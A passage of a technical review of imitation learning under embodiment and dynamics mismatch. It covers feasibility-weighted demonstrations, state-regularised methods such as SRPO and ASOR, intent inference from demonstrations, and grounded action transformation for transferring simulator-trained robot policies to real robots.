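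If the faster recording is the only one, C is −0.42 and the recording's score is 1. The score only ranks demonstrations against each other, so a high score is not evidence that a demonstration is feasible.

### Tests with mostly unsuitable demonstrations

For each simulated body, Cao and colleagues recorded four demonstrators, two with dynamics fairly close to the learner's and two with very different dynamics. They made the helpful recordings scarce, using 50 from each of the closer demonstrators (25 for Half-Cheetah) and 500 from each of the others. The learning Swimmer, for example, could bend its back joint by only 10 degrees. The closer demonstrators could bend theirs by 12 and 20 degrees. Of the other two, one could bend both joints freely and one had a stiff front joint instead of a stiff back one. For the other bodies, the demonstrators differed in foot friction (Walker), leg strength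 (Half-Cheetah) or gravity (Hopper).

The table gives average returns over five runs. The last row is the demonstrators' average return under their own dynamics.

| Method | Swimmer | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 31 | 261 | 2,444 | 3,010 |
| SAIL | −3 | 19 | −603 | −7 |
| Inverse-model score (Cao and Sadigh) | 48 | 227 | 2,594 | 1,916 |
| f-MDP score | 74 | 3,144 | 2,831 | 3,330 |
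| Demonstrators | 106 | 3,098 | 3,229 | 3,460 |

The f-MDP score gave the best result on every body, but the result was overwhelming only on Walker. On Swimmer and Half-Cheetah, its lead over the older inverse-model score could be due to chance (p = 0.12 and 0.19). SAIL came last on every body, although it had done well on Liu and colleagues' altered bodies. One demonstrator supplied all the recordings in those earlier tests, whereas more than 90 percent came from unsuitable demonstrators in these. Cao and colleagues think SAIL suffered because it follows recorded states more strictly than GAIL does.

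They also tested the score on a real Franka Panda arm that had to put a book in the empty part of a shelf. The learner could use only three degrees of freedom, which confined it to a plane. Of the 48 demonstrations, 43 came from the arm with all seven degrees of freedom and five from the arm with three. The learner's average return was 2,746, slightly above the demonstrations' 2,531. The penalty for hitting anything was 10,000, so collisions can't have happened often. The success rate over 100 trials was also significantly higher than with any of the other methods. The score evidently picked out usable demonstrations from a mostly unusable set, but because five of them came from the learner's own body, the test doesn't show how much the learner gained from the other 43.

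### Weights that grow with experience

The f-MDP score is fixed before imitation begins. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* instead updates its weights throughout training. A variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct the learner's own transitions, and it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. If e is its error on a demonstrated transition, that transition's weight in the discriminator's training is

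f = (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A transition counts fully when its error is below τ_low and not at all when it is above τ_high. Both thresholds loosen as training proceeds, so a recording excluded at first can count later, once the learner has improved.

In one simulated test, the recordings showed five different paths to a goal, and the learner was fast enough for only two of them. It reached the goal in every trial with these weights and in half the trials with plain GAIfO. A test on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, is more convincing. People recorded 30 demonstrations of approaching an object and picking it up, deliberately including movements that were too fast or tilted too steeply for the robot to reproduce easily. The policies trained in simulation and then ran on the robot. The weighted method picked up the object in 30 of 40 trials.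 Plain GAIfO and a rival weighting scheme designed to find poor demonstrations rather than infeasible ones each succeeded in six.

These weights mainly reflect what the robot's body can do. Whether a movement is feasible can also depend on terrain, obstacles or the object's position, but the paper leaves that to future work.

### Do good policies visit the same states?

A designer can also filter individual states instead of whole recordings or transitions. This requires some idea of which states remain worth visiting when the dynamics change. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, start from the claim that good policies visit similar states under different dynamics. They trained one policy to balance a pendulum at a gravity of 5 and another at a gravity of 10. Both kept the pendulum nearly upright and moving slowly most of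 the time, but with different torques.

Their method, SRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning. The learner has the task reward and a mixed collection of runs under several dynamics, and it uses the states of good runs as a guide. Formally, it maximises the return subject to

KL[ρ_π(s) ‖ ζ(s)] < ε,

where ρ_π is the learner's state distribution and ζ is that of an optimal policy under other dynamics. Nobody supplies ζ, so SRPO ranks the states in each batch of data by their estimated value. It trains a discriminator to tell the top 20 or 50 percent from the rest, and adds a bonus to the reward in states that resemble the top group.

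Xue and colleagues added SRPO to MAPLE, an existing method for learning from a fixed data set with varying dynamics. This raised the average score over twelve data sets from 0.53 to 0.61, where 1 is expert performance. When they guided the learner by state-action pairs instead of states, the score was only 0.54, so almost all of the gain came from ignoring the actions. The learner's performance also depended on the quality of the guide. On Hopper with ten times the usual density, the learner's return was 3,748 when guided by an expert's states from the original environment, 913 with a mediocre policy's states and 44 with a random policy's.

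The theory behind SRPO needs the same transitions to be feasible under both dynamics:

Σₐ P₁(s'|s,a) > 0 if and only if Σₐ P₂(s'|s,a) > 0, for all s and s'.

Xue and colleagues call such decision processes "homomorphous". They prove that the two optimal policies then have exactly the same state distribution if

Δ > (2 − γ)λκδ/(1 − γ).

The action gap Δ is the smallest loss from taking any action other than the best one. On the right, λ measures how strongly the reward depends on the action itself, and δ bounds the distance between the next states that the two dynamics produce after the same action. The factor κ converts a difference in next states into a difference in actions.

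Read literally, the assumptions exclude many robots, though Xue and colleagues describe them as mild. On the line, an agent with any weaker motor cannot take the stronger agent's longest steps. When actions are continuous, an action very close to the best one usually loses almost nothing, so the gap is zero and the inequality fails. Support for SRPO on simulated robots therefore comes more from experiments than from this theorem. Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that performance is not guaranteed in mazes with different obstacle layouts.

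Their 2025 paper on globally accessible states builds a counterexample from that exception. An agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava, which ends the episode. One block of lava stays in the first row, and another may be in any row from the second to the fifth. The best route in one layout passes through cells that the best route in another layout avoids. When the movable block was in the fifth row, ordinary reinforcement learning scored very low, and adding SRPO didn't help. Both methods treated two cells in that row as good because those cells are good in the other layouts.

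### Matching only the states that every agent can reach

Xue and colleagues' correction, called ASOR, compares the learner with good behaviour only on globally accessible states, those that some policy can reach under every dynamics considered. Let S⁺ be the set of these states. For s in S⁺, the accessible state distribution is

ρ⁺(s) = ρ(s) / Σ ρ(x), summed over all x in S⁺,

and it is zero elsewhere. The learner maximises its return while keeping its state distribution, under each of the dynamics, within a distance ε of the optimal policy's ρ⁺.

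In the example of the demonstrator on the line and the learner that moves in steps of 1/3, the demonstrator could also stop at any multiple of 1/3, so those positions are globally accessible. The position 0.5 is not, because the learner cannot reach it. Removing it from the demonstrator's visits to 0, 0.5 and 1 leaves a target with half the visits at 0 and half at 1. If both agents stay at 1 after arriving, then over 100 visits the target has 99 percent at 1 and the learner can reach 97 percent. ASOR therefore keeps the goal from a recording that would be rejected under the f-MDP score whenever a more feasible one was available. But it loses the route, because the target has no positions between 0 and 1, so the learner needs the task reward to find its way through 1/3 and 2/3.

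SRPO would keep 0.5 in the target. This does little harm on the line, since the learner has to pass close to 0.5 anyway. In the lava world, the misleading states are on a different route, so a bonus for visiting them draws the learner the wrong way.

ASOR's performance guarantee assumes the condition described earlier, which limits detours to M steps and their effect on the reward to R_s. If the learner's state distribution stays within ε of the target under all the dynamics, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, then

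η(π) ≥ max η(π*) − (2R_s + 6λ + 2R_max ε)/(1 − γ).

Here η(π) is the learner's return averaged over the dynamics, max η(π*) is the highest return an optimal policy earns under any of those dynamics, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The learner's shortfall is bounded by the reward lost to detours, the reward's dependence on actions and the remaining mismatch in states, all multiplied by the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ). Some earlier bounds grow with the square of that length. SRPO's condition is the special case in which M is 1 and R_s is 0. When the learner has only m sampled states from the target, the bound loosens by a further amount of order 1/√m, also multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

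The guarantee can still be too loose to be useful. The lava world meets the condition with M = 3 and R_s = 0.03. With a discount factor of 0.99, the R_s term alone comes to 6, but no episode can earn more than 1. By the paper's figures for λ and R_max, the λ term allows the learner to lose half of the largest conceivable return on Ant, but under 0.2 percent of it on Hopper.

### Estimating accessibility from visits

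ASOR is not told which states are accessible. It splits the quantity it needs into two factors:

ρ*⁺(s)/ρ_π(s) = [ρ*(s)/ρ_π(s)] · [ρ_π⁺(s)/ρ_π(s)].

The first factor is high for states with above-average value, as in SRPO. The second is high for accessible states, and ASOR uses the frequency of visits as a stand-in for it. In small problems, it trains several models to predict the next state and treats their agreement as a sign that a state is familiar. In large ones, it uses the error in copying a fixed random network, as AILO's score does. States that rank high on both value and visits form one set, and all the others form a second. A discriminator ω learns to tell the sets apart, and the learner's reward becomes

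r(s,a,s') + c·log ω(s),

with a constant c that sets the strength of the guidance. Nothing else in the underlying algorithm has to change, so ASOR can be added to many kinds of reinforcement learning.

Visit frequency is an imperfect measure of accessibility. Suppose half the data on the line come from the demonstrator's two-step walk and half from the learner's three-step walk. Positions 0 and 1 each receive 29 percent of the visits, 0.5 receives 17 percent, and 1/3 and 2/3 receive 12.5 percent each. A cut-off that keeps only the two most visited positions gives the right answer. A looser one admits 0.5, which the learner can't reach, before the reachable positions 1/3 and 2/3.

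Xue and colleagues tested ASOR on fixed data sets from bodies with normal physics, with three times the normal mass, or in a medium ten times as dense as normal. The table gives average scores on the same kind of scale as before, but they can't be compared with the scores in the SRPO paper because the data differ.

| Body | MAPLE | With SRPO | With ASOR, ignoring visits | With ASOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
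| Walker | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

BCO and SOIL each averaged 0.11 on the same data. ASOR had the best average, but the accessibility filter made a difference only on Hopper, not on Walker or Half-Cheetah. ASOR's gain on Half-Cheetah was also marginal in tests with live practice. Xue and colleagues suggest this is because the Half-Cheetah body can't fall over, so a change in dynamics closes off few states. In the same tests, ASOR helped more on Walker, Ant and a driving simulator with varying traffic.

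In an obstacle-race video game with ten maps, the success rate was 36.1 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning, 37.6 percent with SRPO and 38.7 percent with ASOR. The rates of unnecessary jumps were 6.4, 4.0 and 2.9 percent, respectively. Jumping is part of the best run on maps with large differences in height but wastes time on others. States reached by jumping can therefore mislead the learner, and ASOR is meant to remove such states.

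ASOR assumes one reward function for all the dynamics, so it does not apply when the task varies. Its guarantee also weakens if a very bad state lies on the best route under some dynamics but not others. In the lava world, where the best return is 1, a penalty of 100 on one such cell would raise R_s to 100. Xue and colleagues argue that this would weaken only the theory, and that the method could still work in practice.

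### The cost of filtering

The learners that used the f-MDP score fell short of the demonstrators by 30 percent on Swimmer and 12 percent on Half-Cheetah. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of feasible demonstrations, which may have been too few to learn from once the filter had removed the harmful recordings.

The problem is worse when only an infeasible demonstration shows the goal. Suppose the learner that moves in steps of 1/3 has the original recording of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a second recording in which a weaker agent went from 0 to 1/3 to 2/3 before time ran out. The second recording is feasible and scores 1. The original scores 0.015, so fewer than one training sample in a hundred contains position 1. The learner will imitate stopping at 2/3, although one more step would take it to 1. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the useful demonstrations are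 enough to learn the optimal policy.

Their score also does not correct for a demonstrator that is more limited than the learner. A slow demonstration is feasible for a fast learner and gets full weight, even if it shows a poor way for that learner to do the task. Cao and colleagues name this as a limitation.

Scoring whole recordings adds to the waste, since one impossible movement can condemn an otherwise useful demonstration. Cao and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that GAIfO and many similar methods need complete runs from start to finish. Cloning doesn't, because it learns from each step separately. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) labels each demonstrated step with an inverse model and minimises

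Σₜ wₜ |a'ₜ − π(sₜ)|,

where a'ₜ is the inferred action and wₜ is the feasibility of that step alone. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) makes a sharper cut. It drops any step whose feasibility is below a threshold, and drops the whole recording if too many such steps occur in a row. Neither rule would necessarily save the recording on the line, where both steps are infeasible.

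Obtaining different demonstrations may be better. In the 2025 paper that tested its method on inserting a pipette, people also get visual feedback while they demonstrate, so that they can adapt their movements to the robot. Cao and colleagues use their score to request more recordings from each demonstrator in proportion to its average feasibility. On Swimmer, this gave better policies than asking all four demonstrators equally, although the difference was not statistically significant.

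ASOR can also drop the goal from its target when agents are added, because each new agent can only shrink the set of globally accessible states. If a third agent on the line moves in steps of exactly 0.4, it can never stand at 1. The only position from 0 to 1 that all three agents can reach is then 0, so the target excludes the goal for all of them. Estimating accessibility from visits can have a similar effect even when the goal is reachable. In the lava world, Xue and colleagues found that states far from the start had lower estimated visit counts, and a goal is often far from the start. ASOR's learner still has the task reward to lead it to the goal, but a learner with only demonstrations does not. Such a learner may be safer keeping an infeasible step and aiming for the nearest state it can reach, as AILO's advisor does.

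## Whether matching demonstrated states captures intent

SAIL, I2L and AILO all train a learner to make its states resemble the demonstrator's. The designer usually cares about something else, the result that the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Matching states is the right way to get that result if four premises hold:

1. The demonstrator visited these states because they served the goal.
2. The same states would serve the goal under the learner's dynamics.
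3. The learner can visit them at an acceptable cost.
4. Nothing the learner could do instead would serve the goal better.

The first three make the recording a workable plan for the learner. A method that penalises every departure from the recording also needs the fourth, or it will penalise improvements.

### Drift, traffic and a flat battery

In Liu and colleagues' maze example, the fast robot took certain corridors because they lead to the exit, so its states served the goal. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, suggest that this is typical, hypothesizing that in common tasks the reward depends more on the state than on the action. To test this, they built an adversarial method that uses the same direction of KL divergence as behavioural cloning but also matches the states visited. With four demonstrations on Ant, cloning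 scored 82 and the new method scored 6,607. However, the learner and demonstrator had the same dynamics, and these benchmarks mostly reward forward speed, which is part of the state.

Demonstrators also visit states by mistake. When an expert pilot flips a model helicopter in place, the helicopter tends to drift sideways, and a learner that matches the recorded positions will copy the drift. The usual reply is that mistakes vary from one recording to the next, so a designer with several recordings can separate the mistakes from what the pilot meant to do.

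States that served the demonstrator's goal can also work against the learner's. In the driving example of Xue and colleagues, dense traffic makes the state "safe at high speed" inaccessible, so their method would filter it out. But if the recorded states include only position and speed, not traffic, the learner can still reach all of them, and a filter based on accessibility will keep states that are dangerous in dense traffic.

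The time and energy needed to reach a state can also change. Suppose the slow robot in the maze needs ten times as long as the fast one, and its battery lasts for only half the route. Every corridor is still accessible one step at a time, and the state-matching reward keeps rising as the robot follows the route, until the battery runs out. Xue and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the environments limit how much reward a detour can lose. The designer has to check that assumption or account for time and energy in the training signal.

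### A wall and two routes

The hardest premise to defend is that the learner has no better alternative. Suppose a demonstrator who can't jump walks 12 steps around a low wall to reach a gate. A learner that can jump the wall would reach the gate in 4 steps.

Suppose also that the two routes share only their first and last positions. The walk visits 13 positions, counting the start, and a learner that repeats it matches the demonstrator's state distribution exactly. The jump visits five positions, including three that the demonstrator never visited, and misses 11 of the demonstrator's. The walk is therefore better under state matching, but the jump is better under a reward of −1 per step, with a total of −4 compared with −12 for the walk.

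The learner should jump over the wall if it is only an obstacle, but walk around it if it marks ground to keep off, such as a newly seeded lawn. The demonstrator would have walked around in both cases, so the recording contains no evidence about which is right. The line learner with a gain of 2 has the same problem when it could skip position 0.5.

State matching is arguably the cautious choice here. The demonstrator's route was at least acceptable in the original conditions, while nobody has checked the jump, and eight wasted steps are usually better than a ruined lawn. This argument still depends on the other three premises. If the path round the wall has since flooded, the recorded route is no longer the cautious one. State matching also places what Xue and colleagues describe as an upper bound on performance, since a learner that matches the walk perfectly will always take 12 steps.

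Inferring the demonstrator's reward doesn't settle the question either. A standard model assumes that the demonstrator chooses an option c from a set C with probability

P(c|θ,C) = exp(β R_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β R_θ(c')), summed over all c' in C,

where R_θ(c) is the return of option c under a candidate reward θ, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. Take two candidate rewards. Both give −1 per step, and one also gives −20 for crossing the wall. Every route open to the demonstrator goes round the wall, so the two candidates give each route the same return and the same probability. After seeing the walk, the learner has no more reason to believe one candidate than it had before.

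*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about what the demonstrator could have done. Such a learner can become confident of the wrong intent instead of remaining uncertain. Suppose the demonstrator could not jump, but the learner assumes that it was choosing between the walk and the jump, with β = 1. If steps were the only cost, the demonstrator would have chosen the walk with probability 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.0003. With the penalty for crossing, the probability is almost 1. A learner that began with even odds on the penalty is now 99.97 percent sure that it must not cross the wall.

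Freedman and colleagues found a similar effect in a small simulated grid containing lava. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that passes through lava. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava. Its policy earned 0.67 less than it would have if the learner had assumed the correct set of options, where reaching the goal is worth 2. In tests with randomly chosen sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of error, but a few errors caused very large losses. There are also formal limits on which rewards can be identified from behaviour, but the difficulty in the wall case comes from one missing option.

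### The reward implicit in state matching

State matching can itself be written as reinforcement learning with a reward. Let ρ_E be the demonstrator's state distribution and ρ_π the learner's, each scaled to sum to one. Ghasemipour and colleagues consider a learner that minimises

KL[ρ_π ‖ ρ_E] = E_{s∼ρ_π}[log ρ_π(s) − log ρ_E(s)].

Making this average smaller is the same as making the average of

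r(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

larger, so r(s) acts as the reward. It is GAIL's log-ratio reward with the actions left out, and a discriminator again supplies it.

Suppose the demonstrator spends 10 percent of its time in a doorway. A learner that spends 2 percent of its time there gets a reward of log 5, or 1.61, for each visit. The reward drops to zero when the learner spends 10 percent of its time there and to −0.69 at 20 percent, even though the doorway is just as useful to the task. The reward measures how far this learner falls short of the demonstrator's visits, so a second learner with a different body can't reuse it.

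A reward of only log ρ_E(s), the part that doesn't depend on the learner, would be fixed, but a learner that maximised it would go to the demonstrator's most visited state and stay there. If a delivery robot spent most of the recording waiting for a lift, the learner would go to the lift and keep waiting there indefinitely. The term −log ρ_π(s) prevents this by lowering the reward of any state the learner visits too much.

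In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) look for a fixed reward that can replace the changing one. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, compares the states it visits with the demonstrator's, and raises the reward along trajectories whose states the demonstrator visited more often than the learner did. It repeats this until a policy trained on the reward reproduces the demonstrator's state distribution. On four simulated bodies, policies trained from scratch on the finished reward earned between 82 and 102 percent of the demonstrator's return.

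Ni and colleagues also took a reward learned from a four-legged ant and used it to train an ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. The second ant earned a return of 141, compared with 316 when it trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy moved from the first ant to the second without retraining earned −30. A fixed reward can therefore carry over to new dynamics, with some loss in performance. But that reward is still learned from the states the demonstrator visited. In the wall case, the demonstrator never stood on the wall, so the recording can't determine the reward there.

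### Choosing what to compare

The designer decides which features of the state the learner should match. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that these can be just a walking robot's horizontal coordinates. In the wall case, the learner walks around the wall if the designer compares every position, but jumps over it if the designer compares only the final position and adds a small time penalty. The designer could also compare the final position together with a flag for having crossed the wall. The flag is zero throughout the recording, so the learner will avoid crossing the wall even if crossing it would be harmless.

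Matching the body's pose makes sense when the movement itself matters, or when the result alone gives the learner too little guidance. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot to play tennis. They note that a reward for where the ball lands leaves open how the robot should approach the ball, prepare the swing and follow through. Their imitation reward compares the robot's motion with a human-like version of that motion in six groups of features, including joint positions and velocities. The designer can weight each group separately or switch it off, for instance to match some parts of the body and leave the rest free.

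When the task is to move an object, the object's path often describes the intent better than the demonstrator's pose does. A two-fingered gripper can't reproduce the pose of a human hand, but it can move a cup along the same path to the same shelf. However, the path doesn't specify how to hold the cup, so a robot could match it and still crack the cup.

The target doesn't have to come from a demonstration. Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote a short script that drew points and lines in space, then trained a simulated seven-joint arm to push an object by matching the positions of its tip to them. Such a target can be one that no policy could match exactly. The result fell far short of what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward, which suggests that a few well-placed points can convey roughly what the task is but not how to do it well.

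### When the bodies have different states

If the learner has more joints than the demonstrator, the same set of variables cannot fully describe both. The designer chose a few shared features by hand for Merel and colleagues' arms and for Liu and colleagues' ant and point mass. Other methods learn which states correspond.

Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* that learning the correspondence from unlabelled data is ambiguous. Methods that do this often look for a map that preserves the structure of the demonstrator's world, and many maps may do so. On a number line, for instance, the map from s to −s preserves every distance, but a learner using it would turn the demonstrator's walk to 1 into a walk to −1. A single demonstration on the learner's own body, labelled as good, rules out this map.

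Chu and colleagues' method, AdaptDICE, uses one such demonstration. It starts from a critic Q trained on the demonstrator's data, which estimates how demonstrator-like the behaviour after each action will be. It then learns two maps. G turns a learner's state into a demonstrator's state, and H turns a learner's action into a demonstrator's action. Training minimises the average of

|r(s,a) + γ Q(G(s'), H(s',a')) − Q(G(s), H(s,a))|,

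where r(s,a) is high for actions that resemble the labelled demonstration, and a' is the current policy's action in s'. The maps therefore pair states according to how promising they are, even if the bodies look nothing alike.

The learner finally clones actions from recordings of its own body, which avoids actions that have different effects on it. Each action has the weight

β w_source + (1 − β) w_target.

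The first term comes from the demonstrator's data through the maps, and the second comes from the learner's data alone. AdaptDICE adjusts β to favour whichever estimate appears more accurate.

In the tests, the demonstrator supplied 400 expert runs and 2,000 mixed ones. The learner had one labelled expert run and either 60 or 101 unlabelled runs, most of them random. The unlabelled runs also included ten expert runs on Hopper and table wiping, and one on each of the other tasks. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

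| Task | Change of body | Learner's data only | Demonstrator's weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Extra thigh | 2,534 | 2,039 | 2,290 |
| Ant | Fifth leg | 3,922 | 1,048 | 3,673 |
| Half-Cheetah | Extra back leg | −2 | −2 | 4,171 |
| Block lifting | Different robot arm | 12 | 4 | 39 |
| Door opening | Different robot arm | 58 | 60 | 140 |
| Table wiping | Different robot arm | 14 | 3 | 20 |

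AdaptDICE beat three other cross-domain methods on all six tasks. But on Hopper and Ant, the learner did slightly better when it ignored the demonstrator. The Half-Cheetah result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,659. With five times as many unlabelled runs, the Half-Cheetah average more than doubled to 10,106. The demonstrator's data seem to help most when the learner has too little data of its own.

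If the labelled run came from a body that could jump the wall, the designer would also learn what a competent agent with that ability does, information that no correspondence can supply.

### A demonstrator who can jump

A second demonstrator that can jump can therefore settle the wall case. If it jumps over the wall, the wall was probably only an obstacle. If it walks round although it could have jumped, the calculation that misled the learner earlier is correct, and the learner can be 99.97 percent sure that it should keep off the wall. Any number of recordings from a second demonstrator that can't jump would provide no further evidence.

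State matching makes poor use of this evidence. Suppose the designer pools a recording of the walk with a recording of the jump. The learner can follow both, so Cao and colleagues' feasibility score gives both full weight, and a learner that matches the pooled states has to walk on some runs and jump on others. Avoiding this requires accounting for the fact that only one of the two demonstrators had a choice. A designer can do this by hand, by using only recordings from demonstrators at least as able as the learner. Reward inference can do it automatically if it has the right set of options for each demonstrator.

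### The flight the pilot meant to make

Several recordings from one demonstrator can help with a different problem, the demonstrator's own mistakes. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) observe that an expert's attempts are often flawed in different ways, so together they may encode the path the expert intended. Coates, Abbeel and Ng had already used this idea to fly a model helicopter through aerobatics (*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, 2008).

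Averaging the recordings moment by moment doesn't work. The pilot flies each attempt at a slightly different pace, and the average may be a path that no helicopter could fly. Coates and colleagues instead treat the intended flight as a hidden sequence z that obeys the helicopter's dynamics:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + bₜ + noise.

Here f is a rough model of the helicopter and bₜ is a slowly changing correction for its errors. Each recorded reading yⱼ is a distorted view of the hidden flight,

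yⱼ = z_τ(j) + dⱼ + noise,

where τ(j) is the matching moment in the intended flight and dⱼ is the pilot's gradual drift. The algorithm alternates between lining up the recordings in time and estimating the hidden flight from them.

The method can also use advice from the pilot. The pilot knew that a good flip stays in one place, so Coates and colleagues added this as an extra observation of the hidden flight, allowing for some error because a perfectly stationary flip is impossible. The pilot stated this part of the intent directly, so it did not have to be inferred from behaviour.

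The computer flew better than the pilot's demonstrations in every case. The "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing down, had repeatedly failed when the team wrote the path by hand, but it worked on the first attempt with the inferred path. During in-place rolls, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, half that of the best earlier system. In a full aerobatic show, the average error was 3.29 metres on the first autonomous flight and 1.75 metres after the team added data from such flights to the model.

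The pilot and the computer flew the same helicopter, so these flights didn't test dynamics mismatch. The method removes only errors that vary between attempts or that the advice covers. If none of the demonstrators can jump, they all take the same detour round the wall, and the estimated intended path would include that detour.

### Adding a task reward

The designer can also specify part of the goal directly and use the demonstration for the rest. In the wall case, suppose the learner receives a penalty of 1 for each step and an additional penalty of c for each position that the demonstrator never visited. The total penalty is 12 for the walk and 4 + 3c for the jump, so the learner jumps if c is below about 2.7. With this combined reward, the learner can outperform the demonstrator, which it can't do by strict matching, but the designer has to know what the wall is for before choosing c.

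The choice is easier when the demonstration only has to fill in what the task reward leaves out. In Cheng and colleagues' tennis task, the reward covers the moments around contact with the ball, and recordings of human motion guide the rest. A generative model first learns to produce short segments of human motion. During the robot's training, the model takes the last 0.2 seconds of the robot's motion, adds some noise, and then removes it. The result resembles the robot's original motion but looks more human, and the imitation reward rises as the robot's motion gets closer to it.

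A well-formed swing at the wrong moment would score well on human likeness and still miss the ball. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the model the hitting target and the time left until contact, so that it produces movements suited to that moment. With this information, a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes, and it worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Training with the task reward alone did not achieve this, nor did adding a model that lacked the target and timing. Matching the demonstrated states evidently helped most when the model also had that information.

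The model stays fixed while the policy trains, so several tasks can share it, whereas a discriminator has to be retrained for each policy. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes a related reward, also from a frozen model, for short sequences of actions instead of motion. That reward is just as reusable, but if the learner's dynamics differed from the demonstrator's, it would again favour copying actions over reproducing their results.

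## Grounded action transformation for simulator-trained robots

In Cheng and colleagues' tennis task, the designer wrote part of the goal as a reward and took the rest from recordings of people. Many robots learn from a handwritten reward alone, using reinforcement learning in a simulator. A simulated robot can practise for thousands of episodes without supervision and doesn't wear out or break when it falls. But the simulator's dynamics never quite match the real robot's, so a policy that earns a high return in simulation may do badly in reality. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real problem.

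Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, treat the simulator and the real world as two decision processes that differ only in their transitions. The designer writes the reward, so it is the same in both, and the robot does not have to infer a demonstrator's intent. The method instead imitates how the real world responds to actions, with recorded transitions of the real robot serving as the demonstration and the simulator as the learner.

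### Grounded simulation learning

Errors in a simulator do more harm to a learned policy than to a handwritten one, because training favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that works only in the simulator. Farchy, Barrett and colleagues (2013), in *Humanoid Robots Learning to Walk Faster*, encountered this problem with the NAO, a humanoid robot that universities use for robot soccer. Their simulator, SimSpark, had no joint friction and barely limited motor torque, so training produced walks that moved the joints much faster than a real NAO could.

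Their remedy, grounded simulation learning, is a loop with four steps:

1. The current policy runs on the real robot, which records its states and actions.
2. The designer grounds the simulator, changing it so that its transitions resemble the recorded ones.
3. A search in the grounded simulator looks for policies with a higher return.
4. The real robot tries out the best candidates, and the loop starts again from one that did well.

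Hanna and colleagues write the second step as an optimisation. Let φ stand for whatever the designer can change in the simulator. One way to ground it is to choose

φ* = argmax over φ: Σ log P_sim(h | π, φ),

where the sum runs over the real robot's recorded runs h under policy π. The best φ makes those runs as likely as possible in the simulator.

Farchy and colleagues changed the simulated robot's actions, which were target angles for its joints. They trained a model on ten minutes of real walking to predict the angles that the real joints would reach after each command. They sent the simulator a blend of 70 percent of the original command and 30 percent of the predicted angle. If the real knee would reach only 20 degrees after a command of 30, the simulated knee received a command of 27. The predictions alone were too jittery and often made the simulated robot fall.

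Without grounding, no walk from the simulator was consistently stable on the real robot. Four rounds with grounding raised the speed from 13.5 to 17.1 centimetres per second, a gain of 26.7 percent. Some of this gain came from an expert, who chose which settings of the walk the search explored.

### Transforming the simulator's actions

Farchy and colleagues' blend assumes that a simulated joint reaches whatever angle it is commanded to reach, which isn't quite true. *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (Hanna and Stone, 2017) presents GAT, a method that works out which command would produce the right result in the simulator.

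GAT grounds the simulator one step at a time. The log-probability of a whole run is a sum with one term for each transition, plus terms that φ doesn't affect, so making the transitions likely also makes the run likely. The general form of this objective is

φ* = argmin over φ: Σ d(P(s'|s,a), P_φ(s'|s,a)),

where P is the real dynamics, P_φ is the grounded simulator's, d is a measure of the distance between them, and the sum runs over the recorded real steps.

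Each round of GAT then has six steps:

1. Record: the current policy acts on the real robot and in the simulator.
2. Fit a forward model of reality: the real data train f(s,a) to predict where action a takes the real robot from state s.
3. Fit an inverse model of the simulator: the simulated data train f_sim⁻¹(s,s') to output the action that leads from s to s' in the simulator.
4. Combine the two into the action transformation g(s,a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s,a)).
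5. Search for a better policy in the simulator. Whenever the policy chooses a, the simulator receives g(s,a) instead.
6. Test the candidates on the real robot, and repeat from the best one until the real return stops rising.

The real robot's motors receive the policy's actions without g, because g was needed only to make the simulator respond to those actions as the real robot does.

One reason to correct actions instead of the simulator's physics is that steps 2 and 3 are ordinary supervised learning. Another is that the designer may have no access to settings such as friction, or no quick way to find the right values. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that when the settings are accessible, finding their true values may make transfer more reliable. Correct physics should also hold in situations that the data don't cover.

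Small errors in the two models can make the transformed actions jump from one moment to the next. GAT therefore has a smoothing parameter α between 0 and 1:

g(s,a) = α f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s,a)) + (1 − α) a.

The simulator receives the fully corrected action at α = 1 and the original action at α = 0. In the walking experiments, Hanna and colleagues set α as high as they could without making the simulated robot unstable under its initial policy. In their other experiments, they left it at 1.

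The forward model needs to predict only part of the state. For the NAO, the designers chose the joint angles as the "state variables of interest" and left the simulator to compute how those angles move the body. With this choice, GAT corrects how the joints respond to commands but can't directly correct how the feet grip the carpet.

### A simulator that moves too far

Suppose the robot on the line moves by s' = s + a in the simulator but by s' = s + 0.6a in reality. The forward model learns f(s,a) = s + 0.6a. The inverse model learns that moving from s to s' in the simulator takes the action s' − s. Combining them gives

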